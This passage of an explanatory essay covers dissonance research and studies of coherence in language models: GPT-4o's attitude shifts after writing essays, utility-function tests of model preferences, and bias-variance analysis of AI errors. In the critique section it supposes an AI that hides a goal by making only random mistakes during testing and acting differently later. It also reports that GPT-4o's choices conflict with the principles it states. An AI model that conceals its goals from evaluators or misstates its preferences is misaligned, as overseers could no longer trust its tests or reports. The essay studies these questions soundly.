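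It is unclear whether dissonance caused the change. Students who argued for the policy did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those free to refuse, the students who felt the most discomfort supported the policy least afterwards. Perhaps the strongest opponents felt the most discomfort and changed their views the least. Or perhaps students persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which doesn't require a wish to be consistent.

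*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to commentaries, also criticised the wider research on dissonance for small samples and a lack of open data and methods. The replication weakens the classic evidence that people adjust their attitudes to make sense of what they have freely done. Even the students whose attitudes shifted remained firmly opposed to the policy. But the replication tested only one of several ways to study dissonance, so it doesn't refute the whole theory.

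### Dissonance as a prediction error

In free-energy terms, dissonance could be a prediction error about oneself. A student's model of herself predicts that she won't defend higher fees, but then she writes an essay defending them. She can reduce the error by revising her idea of what she thinks, or by finding another explanation for why she wrote the essay.

Suppose she remembers her support for the increase as 2 on the nine-point scale, with a precision of 9. Her essay suggests support of 8, but with a precision of only 1, since people write essays for many reasons. The precision-weighted average is (9 × 2 + 1 × 8)/10, or 2.6. If a researcher told her to write the essay, it is weaker evidence of what she thinks. Lowering its precision to 0.25 gives an average of about 2.16.

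This version of the theory predicts that choice will matter, but the large replication did not find that effect. A defender could give the essay the same precision in both cases, but that would be choosing the precision to fit the result. The account needs a way to measure precision beforehand.

It also doesn't explain why the error feels unpleasant. Without the discomfort, the account resembles an older rival of dissonance theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Vaidis and colleagues thought the discomfort in their experiment was evidence against that rival.

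### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies in which Banaji and her colleagues tried the same kind of experiment on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it write an essay about Vladimir Putin and then measured its attitude towards him. GPT-4o became more positive about Putin after writing a positive essay and more negative after writing a negative one. The change was much larger when the prompt gave GPT-4o an apparent choice about which essay to write.

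GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people in psychology textbooks than the students in the large replication did. It may have learned this behavior from its training text, which probably included many textbook descriptions of dissonance experiments and many examples of people defending their choices. A model that predicts what such people would say next could show the effect without having anything like discomfort. Lehr and colleagues call the result a functional analogue of a humanlike self, but say it is unclear how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

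The effect may also be short-lived. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the essay could influence GPT-4o's later answers only by being in the text it was continuing. In a new conversation without the essay, its attitude to Putin would be the same as before. This tendency therefore makes the model's answers consistent only within a single conversation. Vaidis and colleagues measured the students' opinions straight after the essay, so their change might not have lasted either.

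### Language models with consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to agreement across conversations. It tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a utility function. Each question described two outcomes from a set of 500 and asked the model to reply only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the order of the outcomes swapped and recorded how often the model chose each one.

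They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities. If one curve is centred on 1 and another on 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the first outcome should be chosen over the second about 84% of the time. The better these curves predict an AI model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are by this standard.

Larger models were more coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. The utilities of lotteries also came closer to the average utilities of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires, even when the model had to supply the probabilities. For example, a model valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election about as much as the average of its values for the possible candidates, weighted by the probabilities it gave them.

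Mazeika and colleagues also predicted utilities from the models' internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that nobody had explained what internal preferences are. But finding information about utilities inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

The method can also hide some kinds of incoherence. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swapped the order of the options. It would look indifferent, although its choices would depend on that order, which is irrelevant. A forced choice also cannot reveal a preferential gap like that of Thornley's collector. To find such gaps, researchers would have to repeat the questions with a small bonus added to one option.

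Other results in the same paper suggest that the models are less coherent overall. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility in only a little over 60% of cases. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly, so its choices can fit a utility function while conflicting with the principles it states.

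Larger models' choices between earlier and later rewards were also less coherent by the usual standard. Their preferences about money more closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a model divides each amount by 1 plus a tenth of the delay in months. It then values $1,500 in a year at $682, so it prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are three years further away, it values the $1,500 at $259 and the $1,000 at $217, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. If it still discounts in the same way three years later, it will prefer the $1,000 instead. People often discount the future like this too.

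Mazeika and colleagues measured how coherent the models' preferences were, not whether the models seek coherence. Their tests gave the models no chance to notice a conflict and repair it. Internal Coherence Maximization does search for coherent answers, but the search is a separate program that uses the model. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, larger models also had more similar utilities, and the researchers suspect that shared training data is the cause. The models' consistency might come from learning the same patterns in that data more accurately, without any pressure to avoid losses.

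### Errors that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied another kind of agreement, between a model's repeated attempts at the same task. They wanted to know whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

A model's error can be divided into two parts. Bias measures how far its average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. With squared errors, the total error is the bias squared plus the variance. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if almost all of its error comes from inconsistency.

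Suppose three coding agents each attempt a task many times, and ten tests check their programs. Each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same eight tests | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 80% of attempts | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Passes each test in 20% of attempts | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

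The first two agents fail equally often, but only the second fails unpredictably. The third fails four times as often as the second but has a much lower error-incoherence. On a single test like these, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves can score as more incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about a model's attitudes toward safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used KL divergences instead of squared distances. Other formulas gave similar results.

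The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were much less consistent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

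Combining several answers reduced the inconsistency. In theory, averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter. With a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, this would lower error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Averaging is a way of seeking coherence, but here the researchers did it for the model. Averaging is also hard to use when an agent acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo an action and try again.

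Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Whether inconsistent errors mean incoherent goals

Critics objected that error-incoherence is weak evidence of whether a system has coherent goals. A very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even though it would almost never fail. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent whenever it was wrong. A good rock-paper-scissors player deliberately varies its moves, so different results on different occasions can serve a single goal.

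Bias can also come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they weren't capable of reaching it. Larger networks reduce this bias because they are more capable, so the reduction isn't evidence that a powerful system would abandon a bad goal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that a powerful system whose errors are almost all variance would be much safer than one with consistent errors, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to serve the same purpose across time and copies of the system. If a system secretly pursued its own goal, its errors would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. He added that AI companies train their models to make fewer errors, but put no meaningful pressure on how the errors divide between bias and variance.

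This reply is persuasive if the tests include situations where the system would act on its goal. A system that hides its goal might make only random mistakes during testing and behave differently later. The measure also requires a known correct result, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, and there rarely is one for hidden or open-ended goals.

Another critic questioned the finding about longer answers. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while a longer one can lead to more. The questions themselves would then make longer answers vary more, even if long reasoning didn't make models less coherent. Dividing the answers at the median length controls for the difficulty of each question, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. Researchers could test it by assigning lengths at random. Hägele and colleagues did give some models larger reasoning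 budgets, which slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one. Allowing more reasoning therefore doesn't seem, by itself, to make errors less consistent.

Critics also thought the paper exaggerated the effect of model size, because in most comparisons errors became more consistent or stayed about the same as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the relationship is complex, but maintained that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors. He and his colleagues revised their summary to clarify that they had measured only the share of error due to variance. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

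Another objection is that long tasks require coherence. An agent that changes its mind every few minutes can't finish a week-long project, so companies that want agents for such projects will train them to keep to a plan. This seems right about successful work, but Hägele and colleagues measured failures. An agent could keep to its plan in nearly every attempt and still fail in a different way each time it fails.

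### Comparing the results for language models

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably more coherent. These results are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistently models ranked outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent their errors were on tasks with correct answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to answer with a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency after long reasoning or many actions. A model could have stable preferences in short answers and still pursue them erratically over a long task.

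Both studies and the work on GPT-4o used models from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and work on much longer tasks, so the two trends may not hold for them.

To test whether a model seeks coherence, researchers would have to show it a conflict in its own answers. They could tell GPT-4o that it claims to value all lives equally, but its choices imply that it values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, and then give it the same choices again. If its answers changed only in that conversation, the result would resemble the essays about Putin. If the model could store what it had learned and its choices stayed consistent in later conversations, it would have repaired the conflict.
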